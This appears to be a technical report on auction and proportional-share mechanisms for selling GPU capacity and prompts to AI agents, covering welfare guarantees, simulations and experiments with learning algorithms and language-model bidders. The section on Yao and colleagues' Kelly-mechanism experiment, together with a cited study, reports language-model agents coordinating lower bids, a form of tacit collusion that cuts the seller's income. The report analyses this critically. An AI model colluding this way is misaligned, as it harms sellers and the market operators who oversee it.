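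The second part of the argument deals with correlation between bidders' values. Models tend to succeed on easy prompts and fail on hard ones, so their values move together. But every bidder can see the prompt, and if the values are nearly independent once the prompt is known, the 86.5% guarantee still holds approximately. The main theorem doesn't give the rate at which the guarantee weakens as the remaining correlation grows, so it can't be used to calculate a percentage for a particular market.

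Trivedi and colleagues tested the idea by predicting each model's value in a set of recorded answers. The prompt alone explained 67% of the variation on average. Adding a rival's value as a predictor explained only another 5 percentage points. The test was somewhat favourable to the idea, because the researchers had estimated every model's value on a prompt from the same group of similar prompts. They point out that such small gains don't prove the near-independence that the theorem requires.

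### A simulated market of 110 models

The recorded answers came from EmbedLLM, a dataset of more than 30,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, question answering and reasoning, with scored responses from 112 language models. Trivedi and colleagues left out two models of unknown size. They set each remaining model's value for a prompt at its estimated chance of answering correctly, minus a cost proportional to its size. They estimated that chance as the model's average score on the 16 most similar prompts. Costs were low, at about 0.008 for a model with 7 billion parameters, on a scale where certainty of a correct answer is worth 1.

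A program, not a language model, chose the bids in this experiment, using a method called fictitious play. Each simulated bidder started by bidding its value. The bidders then took turns moving their bids towards whatever would have earned them the most against the others' current bids, until the bids had almost stopped changing or 100 rounds had passed. Each bidder knew its own value and which of 20 groups the prompt belonged to, but knew only the distribution of its rivals' values within that group.

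The researchers computed two equilibria for every market. In the typical equilibrium, bidders chose their most profitable response. In the adversarial one, they chose the response that reduced welfare the most while still earning at least 95% of the best available profit. With all 110 models bidding, welfare was 99.2% of the maximum in the typical equilibrium and 98.8% in the adversarial one. The competitive-floor formula guaranteed only 79.9% for the same market.

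Sending every prompt in a group to that group's best model achieved 89.4%, and using one model for everything achieved 78.1%. These comparisons slightly favour the auction, because the bidders knew their values for each prompt, while the simple router knew only the group. A router with the same estimates as the bidders would have scored 100%. The result supports the claim that an auction can collect private information from many agents with little loss of welfare, provided that the agents have it. This is a serious condition, because MarketBench found that current agents know too little about their own abilities and costs.

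In most of 100,000 smaller, randomly chosen markets with two, five or ten models, welfare at the typical equilibrium was above 95% of the maximum. Among random markets with the lowest guaranteed share of the maximum welfare, 63% to 64%, 99.9% kept at least 82% at the adversarial equilibrium.

To see what produces the losses, Trivedi and colleagues built four markets of four models each. In all four, the best model for each prompt was worth about 0.55 on average, but the competition differed. The losses below are for the adversarial equilibrium.

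| Models in the market | Gap between best and second-best value | Winner's average shading | Welfare loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four similar generalists | 7.7% | 12.3% | 0.4% |
| Four generalists with different strengths | 17.1% | 19.8% | 1.2% |
| One strong generalist, three niche models | 35.6% | 29.1% | 5.1% |
| Two generalists, two niche models | 15.9% | 22.3% | 0.8% |

The market with one strong generalist has the same structure as Jin and Lu's worst case, and it lost the most welfare. When a second generalist replaced one of the niche models, the loss fell to 0.8%, although half the bidders were still weak. The generalists in the two markets were different models. Winners in the two-generalist market shaded their bids more than winners in the market of four generalists with different strengths, but the two-generalist market lost less welfare. This is consistent with the point that heavy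 shading does little harm when rivals shade similarly.

A GPU market with one large AI company and several small teams could resemble the case in which strategic bidding loses a lot of value. The company would have reason to bid far below what the capacity is worth to it, and would sometimes lose capacity to a much less valuable job.

The 98.8% is not a proven minimum. The method may have missed worse equilibria because the simulated bidders started with truthful bids and mostly lowered them. The bidders also knew how their rivals' values were distributed, which agents in a new market would have to learn.

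### In-house bidders and filtering

A platform can create some of this competition itself. Trivedi and colleagues suggest that it enter a model of its own, announce what the prompt is worth to that model and bid exactly that amount. The bid acts as a reserve price, because any other agent must beat it to win. Welfare is then at least

(1 − 1/e) + (1/e) × (in-house model's average value / average best value)

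of the maximum. An in-house model has an advantage over an ordinary rival here, since it needs to be good only on average and not on every prompt.

In simulations with the strongest model and five random rivals, average welfare was already about 98%, so an average in-house model hardly changed it. The benefit was in the bad cases. At the adversarial equilibrium, 99.9% of markets had welfare above 94%, and this threshold rose to 96% as the in-house model moved into the top half of the ranking.

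A cloud company could do something similar with its own work. If it has a job worth 6 an hour, it can bid 6 for its own GPU and run the job whenever nobody bids more. But if it sets a reserve price of 6 with no job to run, and the only customer values the GPU at 5, the GPU stands idle and all 5 are lost. Amazon's hidden minimum price for spare machines would have been this second kind of reserve if Amazon had no other use for them. The guarantee also assumes that the platform is honest about its value, but a seller can often earn more by exaggerating it.

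The second suggestion is to filter out weak bidders before the auction. In the simulations, a model could bid on a group of prompts only if its average value there was at least a set fraction of the best model's average. Fractions up to 0.6 left average welfare at about 99% and slightly improved the bad cases. Above 0.7, the filter began to exclude models that were the best choice for particular prompts. When only the group's best model could bid, welfare fell to about 91%.

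Filtering looks harder to apply to GPU buyers. A platform can judge a model from its past answers to similar prompts, but a customer's past jobs may reveal little about the next one. A small team that usually runs routine jobs might have an extremely urgent one, and a filter based on its history would exclude the team.

### How far the single-item results carry to GPUs

The general 63% guarantee carries over best to computing capacity. It depends on the payment rule, not the item, so it covers one GPU for one hour as well as one prompt. The 99% figure is much more specific because it comes from 110 models with many close substitutes among them, and nobody has published comparable data on what GPU jobs are worth to their owners.

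One difference is that each simulated auction stood alone, and a bidder that lost a prompt lost it for good. An agent that loses a GPU for this hour can often try again for the next, so it has less reason to bid high now. Its bid may also change later prices, which makes repeated sales considerably harder to analyse. Repetition also gives agents more scope for tacit collusion, which the single-round results do not cover.

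Real agents may not reach an equilibrium. Roughgarden and colleagues show that the 63% guarantee still holds if every agent learns well enough to have no regret, meaning that over a long series of auctions it earns at least as much on average as it would have by always making the best single bid. The guarantee doesn't cover agents that learn badly or follow a crude rule. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that welfare with these agents could be considerably worse than in any equilibrium, or better.

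Budgets weaken the guarantee too. An agent with a job worth $2,000 and a spending limit of $100 cannot bid more than $100. *Composable and Efficient Mechanisms* (Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2012) extends the theory to bidders with budgets by comparing the outcome with a lower target that caps each bidder's value at its budget. The job then counts as $100, so an auction could meet the guarantee while losing the other $1,900 of value.

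### Several items at once

GPU buyers often want more than one chip, and the simplest way to sell many chips is to hold a separate first-price auction for each at the same time. Agents may then fail to coordinate which chips they bid on. Roughgarden and colleagues describe two agents and two items, where each agent values either item at 1, needs only one and can bid on only one. In one equilibrium, each agent chooses an item at random. Half the time they choose the same one and the other goes unsold, so welfare averages 1.5 out of a possible 2. With more agents and items, average welfare falls towards 63% of the maximum.

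If each additional GPU is worth no more to an agent than the one before, and the agents' values are independent, every equilibrium of the separate auctions still keeps at least 63% of possible welfare. Under the looser condition that two bundles are never worth more together than separately, the guarantee is 50%. *Tight Bounds for the Price of Anarchy of Simultaneous First Price Auctions* (Christodoulou, Kovács and colleagues, 2013) gives examples that reach both limits, so neither guarantee can be improved.

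*On the Inefficiency of Standard Multi-Unit Auctions* (de Keijzer, Markakis and colleagues, 2013) studies a setting closer to the sale of hours on identical GPUs. Agents submit a bid for each unit they want, and the highest bids win. If winners pay their own bids, the guarantees are again 63% and 50%. The 63% guarantee may be too pessimistic, because the worst example that Christodoulou and colleagues found for identical units with falling values still kept about 90%.

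If all winners pay the highest losing bid instead, the guarantee for falling values drops to about 32%, and even that assumes nobody bids above its value. Suppose ten GPUs are for sale. Agent 1 values one GPU at 10 and has no use for more, while agent 2 values each GPU at 1. The best allocation gives agent 1 one GPU and agent 2 nine, for a welfare of 19. But if agent 1 bids 1 for each of the ten and agent 2 bids nothing, agent 1 gets them all for free, and agent 2 cannot profit by outbidding it. Nine GPUs then sit idle, and welfare is 10.

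Correlated values cause greater welfare losses with several items than with one. *Simultaneous Auctions are (almost) Efficient* (2012) contains an example in which each agent needs only one item, yet the loss grows without limit, though slowly, as the number of agents rises. Since agents' values for GPUs are probably correlated, the 63% guarantee for several items is less dependable than the guarantee for a single item.

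### Why linked chips break the guarantees

None of these guarantees for several items covers complements. Take agents A and B from the earlier two-GPU example, without C. A needs both GPUs and values the pair at 10, while B needs only one and values it at 6, so A should get both. But if the seller auctions each GPU separately, A would have to bid about 6 on each to keep B out, paying 12 for a pair worth 10. If B wins one GPU, A has no use for the other and stops bidding. B can then lower its bid to almost nothing, but then A could win both cheaply.

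No set of fixed bids is stable here. Hassidim, Kaplan and colleagues (2011) analysed this kind of contest in *Non-Price Equilibria in Markets of Discrete Goods* and found equilibria in which both agents randomise their bids. With the values above, A bids the same random amount on each GPU, and B picks one GPU and bids a random amount on it. A then gets both GPUs only 56% of the time, and 27% of the time it pays for a single GPU that it can't use. Welfare averages about 8.25 instead of 10, and A's expected gain is zero. Economists call A's risk of paying for only one GPU the exposure problem, and a cautious agent might avoid it by not bidding.

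The proof of the 63% guarantee fails for the same reason. It works only if an agent can bid a fraction of its value for each item and gain something from every item it wins, but an agent that needs a complete set gains nothing from part of one.

The guaranteed share of welfare shrinks as jobs need more chips. Feige, Feldman and colleagues proved in *A Unifying Hierarchy of Valuations with Complements and Substitutes* (2014) that separate first-price auctions keep at least 1/(2k) of possible welfare when agents' values depend on linked sets of at most k items. That is 25% for pairs, about 6% for sets of eight and less than 1% for sets of 64. They also found examples in which the loss grows in proportion to k, so a better proof could not remove the problem.

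These are worst cases, and nobody has measured how close real GPU jobs come to them. Hassidim and colleagues also proved that the allocation is efficient whenever the agents settle on stable fixed bids, but with complements such bids often don't exist.

A different simple auction would not solve the problem in general. Roughgarden and colleagues explain that no auction can guarantee a constant share of welfare for every kind of complement unless the number of bids an agent may submit grows exponentially with the number of items. For example, 64 distinct chips form about 18 billion billion possible sets. If the chips were interchangeable, an agent could name one price for each quantity, but a job that needs a connected cube of machines also depends on which chips it gets.

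Bids on whole bundles remove the exposure problem, since an agent that needs 64 chips wins all of them or pays nothing. The seller then has to work out which bundles fit together. Syrgkanis and Tardos studied a family of auctions in which the seller fills bundle bids by a greedy rule and winners pay their bids. They showed that if the rule always finds at least 1/c of the highest possible total, every equilibrium keeps at least about 1/(c + 0.58) of possible welfare. A rule that always finds at least half the highest total would guarantee about 39%.

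## Proportional sharing: dividing capacity by the size of each bid

Proportional sharing gives every bidder part of the capacity, in proportion to its bid. It is also known as the Kelly mechanism, after Frank Kelly, who proposed it in 1997 for sharing network links. Google's internal market for training chips also divides capacity in proportion to the money each bidder offers. In equilibrium, the rule achieves at least three quarters of the maximum possible welfare, but only if each extra unit of capacity is worth no more to an agent than the one before, which is not true of many large GPU jobs.

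### The rule and its price

Agent i bids an amount x_i, pays it whatever happens, and receives

share of agent i = x_i / X

where X is the sum of all bids. If three agents bid $60, $30 and $10 for 50 GPUs, they get 30, 15 and 5, and each pays $2 per GPU. Each agent submits a single number, so it does not have to list what every possible quantity would be worth to it.

Suppose each agent treats the price as fixed. It then raises its bid until the value it places on one more GPU falls to the price. Because every agent faces the same price, the last GPU is worth the same to each agent that has any, and moving a GPU from one agent to another cannot raise welfare. Kelly proved that such a price exists and that the resulting allocation is efficient.

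An agent can reasonably ignore its effect on the price when it buys a tiny part of a large pool, but it has good reason to consider that effect when it buys a third of the pool.

### Two agents who foresee their effect on the price

Suppose one unit of capacity is worth 2 to agent 1 and 1 to agent 2, and each agent's value is proportional to the share it gets. If both agents took the price as given, the price would settle at 2, agent 1 would get the whole unit, and welfare would be 2.

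An agent that understands the rule chooses its bid x to maximise

v × x / (x + s) − x

where v is its value per unit and s is its rival's bid. The best choice is √(vs) − s. Against a bid of 2/9, agent 1 does best to bid 4/9, and against 4/9, agent 2 does best to bid 2/9, so these bids are a Nash equilibrium. Agent 1 gets two thirds of the capacity and agent 2 gets one third. Welfare is 2 × 2/3 + 1 × 1/3 = 5/3, or 83% of the maximum.

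The price is only 2/3, and agent 1 values more capacity at 2 per unit. It holds back because a higher bid would also raise the price of the two thirds it already gets. Johari and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game*, express this as a condition that every agent with a share must meet in equilibrium:

value of one more unit × (1 − share) = price

Agent 1's discounted value is 2 × 1/3, and agent 2's is 1 × 2/3. The larger buyer discounts its value more heavily, so it gets too little capacity.

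This is a form of bid shading that occurs even though both agents know each other's values exactly. With the same information, a first-price auction for the whole unit would have given it to agent 1.

### The guarantee of three quarters

Johari and Tsitsiklis proved that the equilibrium achieves at least 75% of the maximum possible welfare, however many agents take part. They assumed that each agent's value rises smoothly with its share, that each extra unit is worth no more than the last, and that receiving no capacity is worth at least zero. Under these assumptions, exactly one equilibrium exists when there are two or more agents.

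The worst case is easy to find, because they also showed that it occurs when every unit is worth the same to a given agent. Suppose the agent with the highest value, 1 per unit, gets a share d. By the condition above, the price is 1 − d. If its rivals are so small that they barely affect the price, they hardly hold back at all, and their value per unit is also about 1 − d. Welfare is therefore

d + (1 − d)²

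which is lowest at d = 1/2, where it equals 3/4. One agent values capacity at 1 per unit, a crowd of small agents values it at about half that, and the crowd ends up with half the capacity.

The worst-case loss is smaller with fewer rivals. The same calculation gives a minimum welfare of about 76% of the maximum for one large agent and ten small ones, and 82.8% for two agents, so the example with values of 2 and 1 is close to the worst case for two agents. As in first-price auctions, one AI company bidding against many small teams is a risky case. Welfare could fall to nearly 75% of the maximum if the company's jobs were worth about twice as much per GPU as the teams' jobs.

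The guarantee also holds when agents bid separately for several resources, even if a job needs them in fixed proportions, such as GPU time and network bandwidth, as long as half of each lets the job run at half speed. The guarantee is weaker when the seller can add capacity at a cost. Up to about 34% of the surplus can then be lost, according to *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game: The Case of Elastic Supply* (Johari, Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2018).

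The 75% figure also assumes that agents' bids have settled and that agents know each other's values. Christodoulou, Sgouritsa and Tang (2015) point out the second assumption in *On the Efficiency of the Proportional Allocation Mechanism for Divisible Resources*. In *Welfare guarantees for proportional allocations*, Caragiannis and Voudouris (2014) derived bounds for agents that don't know each other's values and for agents whose bids keep changing as they learn.

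As in first-price auctions, a welfare guarantee can hold even if bids never settle, provided agents learn without regret. Suppose the agent that values capacity most values all of it at v, with every unit worth the same. If it always bid v/4, it would earn at least v/2 minus its rivals' total bid, whatever they bid. If it learns without regret, it earns at least that much on average, and its rivals at least break even. The seller's income includes the rivals' bids, so adding it to the agents' earnings gives average welfare of at least v/2, half the maximum.

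### Jobs that need a minimum number of chips

A training run that needs 64 GPUs and can do nothing with 63 violates the main condition, because the 64th GPU adds more value than the first 63 combined. Proportional sharing handles such a job badly because an agent learns how much capacity it has bought only after everyone has bid.

Suppose a pool has 1,000 GPUs and an agent expects its rivals to bid $10,000 in total. A bid of $684 would get it 64 GPUs. If the rivals bid $11,000 instead, the agent gets only 58, which is too few to start its run. This is another form of the exposure problem in separate auctions. The agent can protect itself by bidding more than it expects to need, but then it pays for GPUs it may not use.

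Dividing time instead of chips avoids some of this. In the earlier two-GPU example, agent A needs both GPUs at once. With a half share, it could use both for 30 minutes of each hour if its job can pause and resume with little overhead. This would not help a job that must finish within the hour.

### Making shares respond more strongly to bids

The rule loses value because an agent with a high value gains too little capacity when it bids more. Caragiannis, Fotakis and Skoulakis (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Uniform-Price Resource Allocation Mechanisms*, change the formula so that shares are proportional to each bid raised to the power 1/α, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the seller chooses. All agents still pay the same price per unit. The guaranteed share of welfare becomes

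(1 + 2√α) / (1 + √α)²

This gives the familiar 75% when α is 1, 89% when it is 0.25 and 99% when it is 0.01. In the example with values of 2 and 1, setting α to 0.25 raises agent 1's share from 67% to 82%, and welfare from 83% to 91% of the maximum. The seller's income also rises, from 0.67 to 0.95, because the agents compete harder.

Caragiannis and colleagues also simulated agents that chose their bids with a standard learning algorithm. In one test, one agent valued the capacity at between 0.9 and 1, and nine others valued it at no more than 0.1. Each agent valued every unit equally. Average welfare was 0.50 under the ordinary rule and 0.92 with α at 0.1, compared with a maximum of about 0.95. The 0.50 is far below three quarters of the maximum, so it cannot be the welfare of agents in equilibrium and must include losses from trial and error. When all the agents drew their values from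 the same range, changing α made almost no difference.

Other designs still charge each agent its bid and change only how bids translate into shares. The best such rule for two agents guarantees 7/8 of the maximum possible welfare, as Caragiannis and Voudouris (2017) recount in *The efficiency of resource allocation mechanisms for budget-constrained users*. Some rules achieve full efficiency in equilibrium but charge agents different prices per unit.

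### Fixed budgets on a shared cluster

The results so far assume that agents keep any money they do not bid. But when an organisation gives its members computing credits, leftover credits may be worth nothing to them. Feldman, Lai and Zhang (2005) studied this case in *A Price-Anticipating Resource Allocation Mechanism for Distributed Shared Clusters*. In their model, each user divides a fixed budget among many machines and receives a share of each machine in proportion to its bid there.

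For two users with equal budgets, the guarantee is again 75%, but for m users it shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. Suppose a cluster has 10 machines and 110 users, each of whom would get a total value of 1 from having the whole cluster. Ten users are specialists, each with a job that runs on only one machine, and no two need the same machine. The other hundred can use all the machines equally well. The best allocation gives each specialist the machine it needs, for a welfare of 10.

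In equilibrium, the hundred generalists spread their budgets evenly and each specialist bids everything on one machine. A specialist gets only one eleventh of the machine it needs, and total welfare is about 1.8. The generalists value each machine at only 0.1, but they have nothing else to spend their budgets on, so their bids are a poor measure of how much they value the machines.

Results looked much better in typical cases. Feldman and colleagues simulated 100 machines and 5 to 150 users, with preferences that were either random or based on each user's need for resources such as processing power and memory. Welfare in equilibrium was about 90% of the maximum. When every user repeatedly chose its best response to the others' bids, the bids settled within five rounds.

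They also measured fairness. The worst-off user got at least 65% as much value as the best-off one, and no user valued another's allocation more than about 3% above its own. The allocation with the highest welfare could leave some users with nothing. A manager who needs every team to stay willing to use the system might accept a 10% loss in welfare to avoid that.

The bids did not always settle when each user could use only 5 or 20 machines. This happened when there were between one and two competitors per machine, so that one user's change in bids could provoke a large response from another. Overall efficiency remained high, but fairness fell when the limit was five machines. The simulations also assumed that users always had more work to run and that sharing a machine added no overhead. The second assumption is doubtful for GPU jobs that fill a chip's memory.

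### An experiment with language-model agents

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had language models bid under the Kelly mechanism. Each agent ran on Google's Gemini Pro in a separate session and could not communicate with the others. In each round, the agents bid simultaneously and then learned the result. An agent's payoff was its value per unit times its share, minus its bid.

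The agents' bids depended heavily on their instructions. Agents prompted to maximise their profit in the current round only chose their best responses, and their bids converged to the Nash equilibrium, apart from small random deviations.

In a second prompt, Yao and colleagues set a horizon of ten rounds and explained that if all agents lowered their bids by the same factor, they would keep the same shares and pay much less. They also advised each agent to signal with a very low bid, match a rival that bid low, and punish one that took advantage. In the two-agent trials they plotted, the agents lowered their bids together and ended with much higher profits than in the Nash equilibrium.

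The plan these agents carried out came largely from their prompt, so the result shows that they could coordinate through bids alone, but gives little evidence that they would have thought of doing so themselves. Prompts can also influence bidding less directly. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) shows that a change of wording was enough to make language-model bidders bid lower in first-price auctions.

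When there were more than two agents, they cooperated only if they saw each rival's bid. When they saw only the total, they behaved somewhat erratically and did not reach the high-profit outcome. An agent needs only the total to calculate its own payoff, but it cannot tell from the total which rivals are cooperating, so it does not know which to match or punish.

Simpler software bids well when it has only the total of the bids. In *Learning in Proportional Allocation Auctions Games*, Ben Mazziane, Mboulou Moutoubi and colleagues (2026) simulated up to 20 learning agents that used only their own values and their rivals' combined bid. When all the agents used the same updating rule, their bids reached the Nash equilibrium under most of the rules tested. When the agents used different rules, the bids sometimes kept oscillating, but average payoffs stayed close to those in equilibrium. A seller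 could therefore make cooperation between bidders harder by publishing only the total, and conventional algorithms would still have the information they need.

### Lower bids and the same allocation

Yao and colleagues conclude that the agents reached the social optimum, which they define as the outcome that maximises the agents' total payoff minus their bids. This definition leaves out the seller's income, so any cut in bids that keeps the shares the same counts as an improvement, whereas under the definition of welfare used here it only moves money from the seller to the buyers.

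In one of the paper's examples, agent 1 valued the capacity at 2, and both agents began by bidding 0.50. Those bids are a Nash equilibrium only if agent 2 also valued the capacity at 2. Agent 1 then cut its bid to 0.10 and agent 2 cut its bid to 0.20. Agent 1 reasoned that both would do well if they both bid 0.10.

| Bids of agents 1 and 2 | Agent 1's profit | Agent 2's profit | Seller's income | Welfare |
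|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.10 and 0.20 | 0.57 | 1.13 | 0.30 | 2.00 |
| 0.10 and 0.10 (agent 1's aim) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 2.00 |

Welfare is 2 in every row because the capacity is worth the same to both agents, so any way of dividing it is efficient. The agents therefore could not raise welfare above its level at the Nash equilibrium.

With values of 2 and 1, welfare could be higher than it is in equilibrium, but lowering both bids in the same proportion does not raise it. If both agents cut their equilibrium bids to a tenth, their shares stay at two thirds and one third, and welfare stays at 5/3. Their combined profit rises from 1 to 1.6, while the seller's income falls from 0.67 to 0.07. Agent 2 would have to give up its share for welfare to reach the optimum.

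Matching each other's bids could even make the allocation worse. If two agents with values of 2 and 1 bid the same amount, each would get half the capacity, and welfare would be 1.5 instead of 1.67. This may be unlikely, because Yao and colleagues found that agents stopped treating each other as equals when the gap between their values was large. When the gap is small, splitting the capacity equally reduces welfare only slightly.

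A seller might try to protect its income by adding a fixed bid of its own, as the version of the rule that Ben Mazziane and colleagues analyse allows. But when agents lower their bids together, the seller's bid can turn what would have been only a transfer of money into a loss of welfare. Suppose the seller adds a bid of 0.10 in the example from the table. When the agents bid 0.50 each, they get 91% of the capacity between them. When they bid 0.10 each, they get only 67%, but each earns 0.57 instead of 0.41, so they still gain by lowering their bids together. If the seller has no use for the remaining third, welfare falls from 1.82 to 1.33.

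## How well learning algorithms and language models bid

The welfare guarantees for first-price auctions and proportional sharing apply to agents that have reached an equilibrium or that learn without regret, but real software may do neither. When agents use standard learning algorithms in simple repeated auctions, the one that values the item most usually wins, though sometimes at a surprisingly low price. Recent language models bid almost perfectly in some textbook auctions but lose more than a third of the possible welfare in other markets.

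### Random bids as a baseline

A market can produce high welfare even if its traders have no skill. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced human traders with programs that made random bids and offers in a double auction, where buyers and sellers both name prices and trade when a bid meets an offer. The only restriction was a budget constraint that stopped buyers from paying more than their value and sellers from accepting less than their cost. This was enough to bring welfare close to 100% of the maximum.

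Suppose two agents would pay up to 10 and 6 for a GPU-hour, and two hardware owners have costs of 3 and 7. Welfare, the total gain from trade, is highest at 7, when the only trade is between the agent willing to pay 10 and the owner with a cost of 3. If that agent buys from the owner with a cost of 7 instead, the gain is only 3, but the other agent can then buy from the owner with a cost of 3 and add another 3. If trading continues until no profitable trade is left, welfare is at least 6.

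*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that random traders do much worse without the budget constraint because they can trade at a loss. The constraint, which critics have called unnatural, is less so for a bidding agent, because its owner can set a maximum price for each purchase.

Random bidding can also produce high welfare in an ordinary auction. If two agents value a GPU at 10 and 8, and each bids a random amount between zero and its value, the agent with the higher value wins 60% of the time. Average welfare is 9.2, or 92% of the maximum. Allocating the GPU by coin toss would achieve 90%. High welfare is therefore weak evidence of good bidding unless random bids would have done clearly worse.

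### How a regret-minimising agent learns

A learning algorithm can improve its bids without any theory of what its rivals will do. One common approach is to keep regret low, where

regret = profit from the best fixed bid − actual profit

Suppose an agent values an item at 10 and faces rival bids of 4, 7 and 5 in three first-price auctions. It bids 5, 6 and 8, so it wins the first and third auctions and earns 5 + 2 = 7. If it had bid 6 every time, it would have won the same two auctions and earned 8. No other whole-number bid used every time would have earned more, so its regret is 8 − 7 = 1. A regret-minimising agent is one whose average regret per auction shrinks towards zero over a long series.

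A standard algorithm of this kind, multiplicative weights, starts with a list of possible bids and gives each the same weight. It picks a bid at random, with a probability proportional to the bid's weight. After the auction, it works out what every bid on the list would have earned and updates all the weights:

new weight = old weight × (1 + learning rate × profit from that bid)

With a learning rate of 0.01, the weight of a bid that would have earned 4 rises by 4%, while the weight of a bid that would have lost the auction stays the same. Over thousands of auctions, the agent chooses the profitable bids more and more often.

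The agent needs to know the highest rival bid to make this update. If the seller tells losers only that they lost, the agent needs a slower version of the algorithm that learns only from the bids it made.

### What repeated auctions converge to

In *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) simulated two agents that used multiplicative weights to bid repeatedly for the same kind of item. One owner valued the item at 1 and the other at 0.5. Neither agent could bid above the value its owner reported to it.

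Under the first-price rule, the weaker agent ended up bidding about 0.5 and the stronger one slightly more, so the stronger agent won almost every time at a price of about 0.5. This matches the Nash equilibrium of a single auction in which both values are known. Kolumbus and Nisan proved that a large class of algorithms, those that rarely repeat bids that have done poorly, can converge only to this outcome. They did not prove that the bids always converge, and some other regret-minimising algorithms can settle at much lower prices.

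Under the second-price rule, the stronger agent again won, but it paid only about 0.27 on average, compared with the 0.5 it would have paid if both agents had bid their values. The price stays low because the weaker agent stops learning. At first both agents bid across their full ranges, and the weaker agent occasionally wins, which adds some weight to its higher bids. Once the stronger agent has learned to bid above 0.5, the weaker one loses whatever it bids. All its possible bids then earn zero, so their weights stop changing, and it keeps setting the price with more or less random bids between 0 and 0.5.

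Both auctions end up with the efficient allocation, but the seller earns only about half as much under the second-price rule.

### Why an owner might mislead its own agent

The low price gives some owners a reason to misreport their values to their agents. Suppose one owner values the item at 0.4 and a rival values it at 0.5. If both report truthfully, the first owner's agent always loses. If the first owner instead reports a value of 1, the agent wins and pays about 0.27 on average, so the owner gains about 0.13 per auction. Kolumbus and Nisan confirmed in simulations of 50,000 auctions that exaggerating is profitable. The exaggeration also lowers welfare from 0.5 to 0.4, because the item goes to the owner who values it less.

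The rival's owner could exaggerate too. Kolumbus and Nisan call this contest between owners a meta-game. Under the second-price rule, they found multiple possible equilibria and no natural way to predict which one owners would reach.

If the agents converge as described, the winner of a first-price auction pays roughly the second-highest reported value. The owners are then in effect taking part in a second-price auction, so they gain nothing by misreporting their values. Owners who use these agents can safely report truthfully only in the first-price auction, whereas people who bid directly are usually advised to be truthful only in the second-price auction.

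The result for first prices does not extend to several unequal items. Kolumbus and Nisan studied a first-price auction of two advertising slots, one with half as many clicks as the other, between two owners with the same true value. In the owners' equilibrium, one exaggerates its value as much as possible and the other understates its value somewhat. The seller's share of welfare drops from 31% to 11%. Selling fast and slow GPUs together could create similar incentives. Their companion paper, *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021), found reasons to misreport in other repeated games.

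These simulations keep every owner's value fixed. An hourly GPU auction would take almost six years to reach 50,000 rounds, and the owners' jobs would change many times in that period. Auctions for single requests could provide enough rounds much sooner. *Inference Auctions* (2026) proposes such an auction for the capacity to serve language-model requests at busy times. It includes a bidding agent that adjusts its bids to what it has already spent, and the agent's average regret shrinks towards zero. If several users run such agents, the possible welfare loss depends on how differently the agents scale their bids, much as uneven shading causes the losses in first-price auctions.

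Some learning rules are poorly suited to a market that becomes more competitive. The agents in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and a learning algorithm adjusted their bids by comparing each profit with a running average of earlier profits. Suppose an agent used to earn 3 per auction, but now has to bid higher to win and earns only 1. The algorithm counts this as 2 below average and lowers the next bid, even if 1 was the most the agent could have earned. The agent then bids too low because of a flaw in its learning, and gains no strategic benefit from doing so.

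### Language models in laboratory auctions

Language models can start bidding without thousands of practice rounds. *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub, 2026) compares them with a simple learning algorithm in simulated double auctions for electricity. The language-model agents traded more at the start, when the algorithm was still trying out prices. When the researchers moved both to a different market, the algorithm's results fell sharply, but the language-model agents still traded well.

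Bids are easiest to judge when one strategy is best whatever the rivals do. In *Learning from Synthetic Labs*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 auctions with GPT-4 models, usually with three bidders. Over 15 rounds, each agent wrote a plan, learned its value, bid, saw everyone's bids and revised its plan. In first-price auctions, the agents bid more than the equilibrium for bidders who care only about average profit, as people tend to do. In second-price auctions, they often bid below their values, whereas people more often bid above theirs.

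The agents did better in a clock auction, in which the price rises and each bidder only decides whether to stay in. The last bidder left wins and pays the price at which the last rival dropped out. The best strategy is to leave when the price reaches what the item is worth to the bidder. If every bidder does this, the winner and price are the same as with truthful bids in a second-price auction. Bidders can follow this strategy without working out why a truthful sealed bid is safe.

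In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) repeated the comparison with four other models. Three bidders drew values between $0 and $49, and the table gives the average difference between their bids (or exit prices) and their values.

| Model | Year | Sealed second-price auction | Clock auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2024 | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2024 | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
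| GPT-4o | 2024 | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2025 | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

In the sealed auction, Claude's bids typically differed from its value by about $2. Its small average difference understates this error because bids above and below its value partly cancelled out.

The low bids in the sealed auction were mistakes. In many of their written plans, the models reasoned as if they were in a first-price auction and aimed to keep a profit margin. GPT-4o planned to bid below its value in 66% of first-price auctions and 68% of second-price auctions, so the payment rule made almost no difference to its approach.

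When Zhu and colleagues briefly explained to the models that a bid determines whether they win and not what they pay, the average error fell from $3.20 to $1.95. Asking the models to think about their rivals' bids raised it from $3.16 to $3.93. An owner who wants an agent to bid well may therefore do better to explain the payment rule than to ask for more strategic thought.

Newer models made almost no mistakes under the standard description, with an average error of 3 cents across GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. But when Zhu and colleagues described the same payment rule as a "price to win" set by the other bids, Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to about $8.70. In many of its plans, the model correctly derived the equilibrium for a first-price auction, which with three bidders is to bid two thirds of one's value, but the auction was not first-price.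 Gemini 2.5 Flash's error rose to $2.24, and the two GPT-5 models were unaffected. A GPU seller that describes its auction in an unusual way could cause the same errors.

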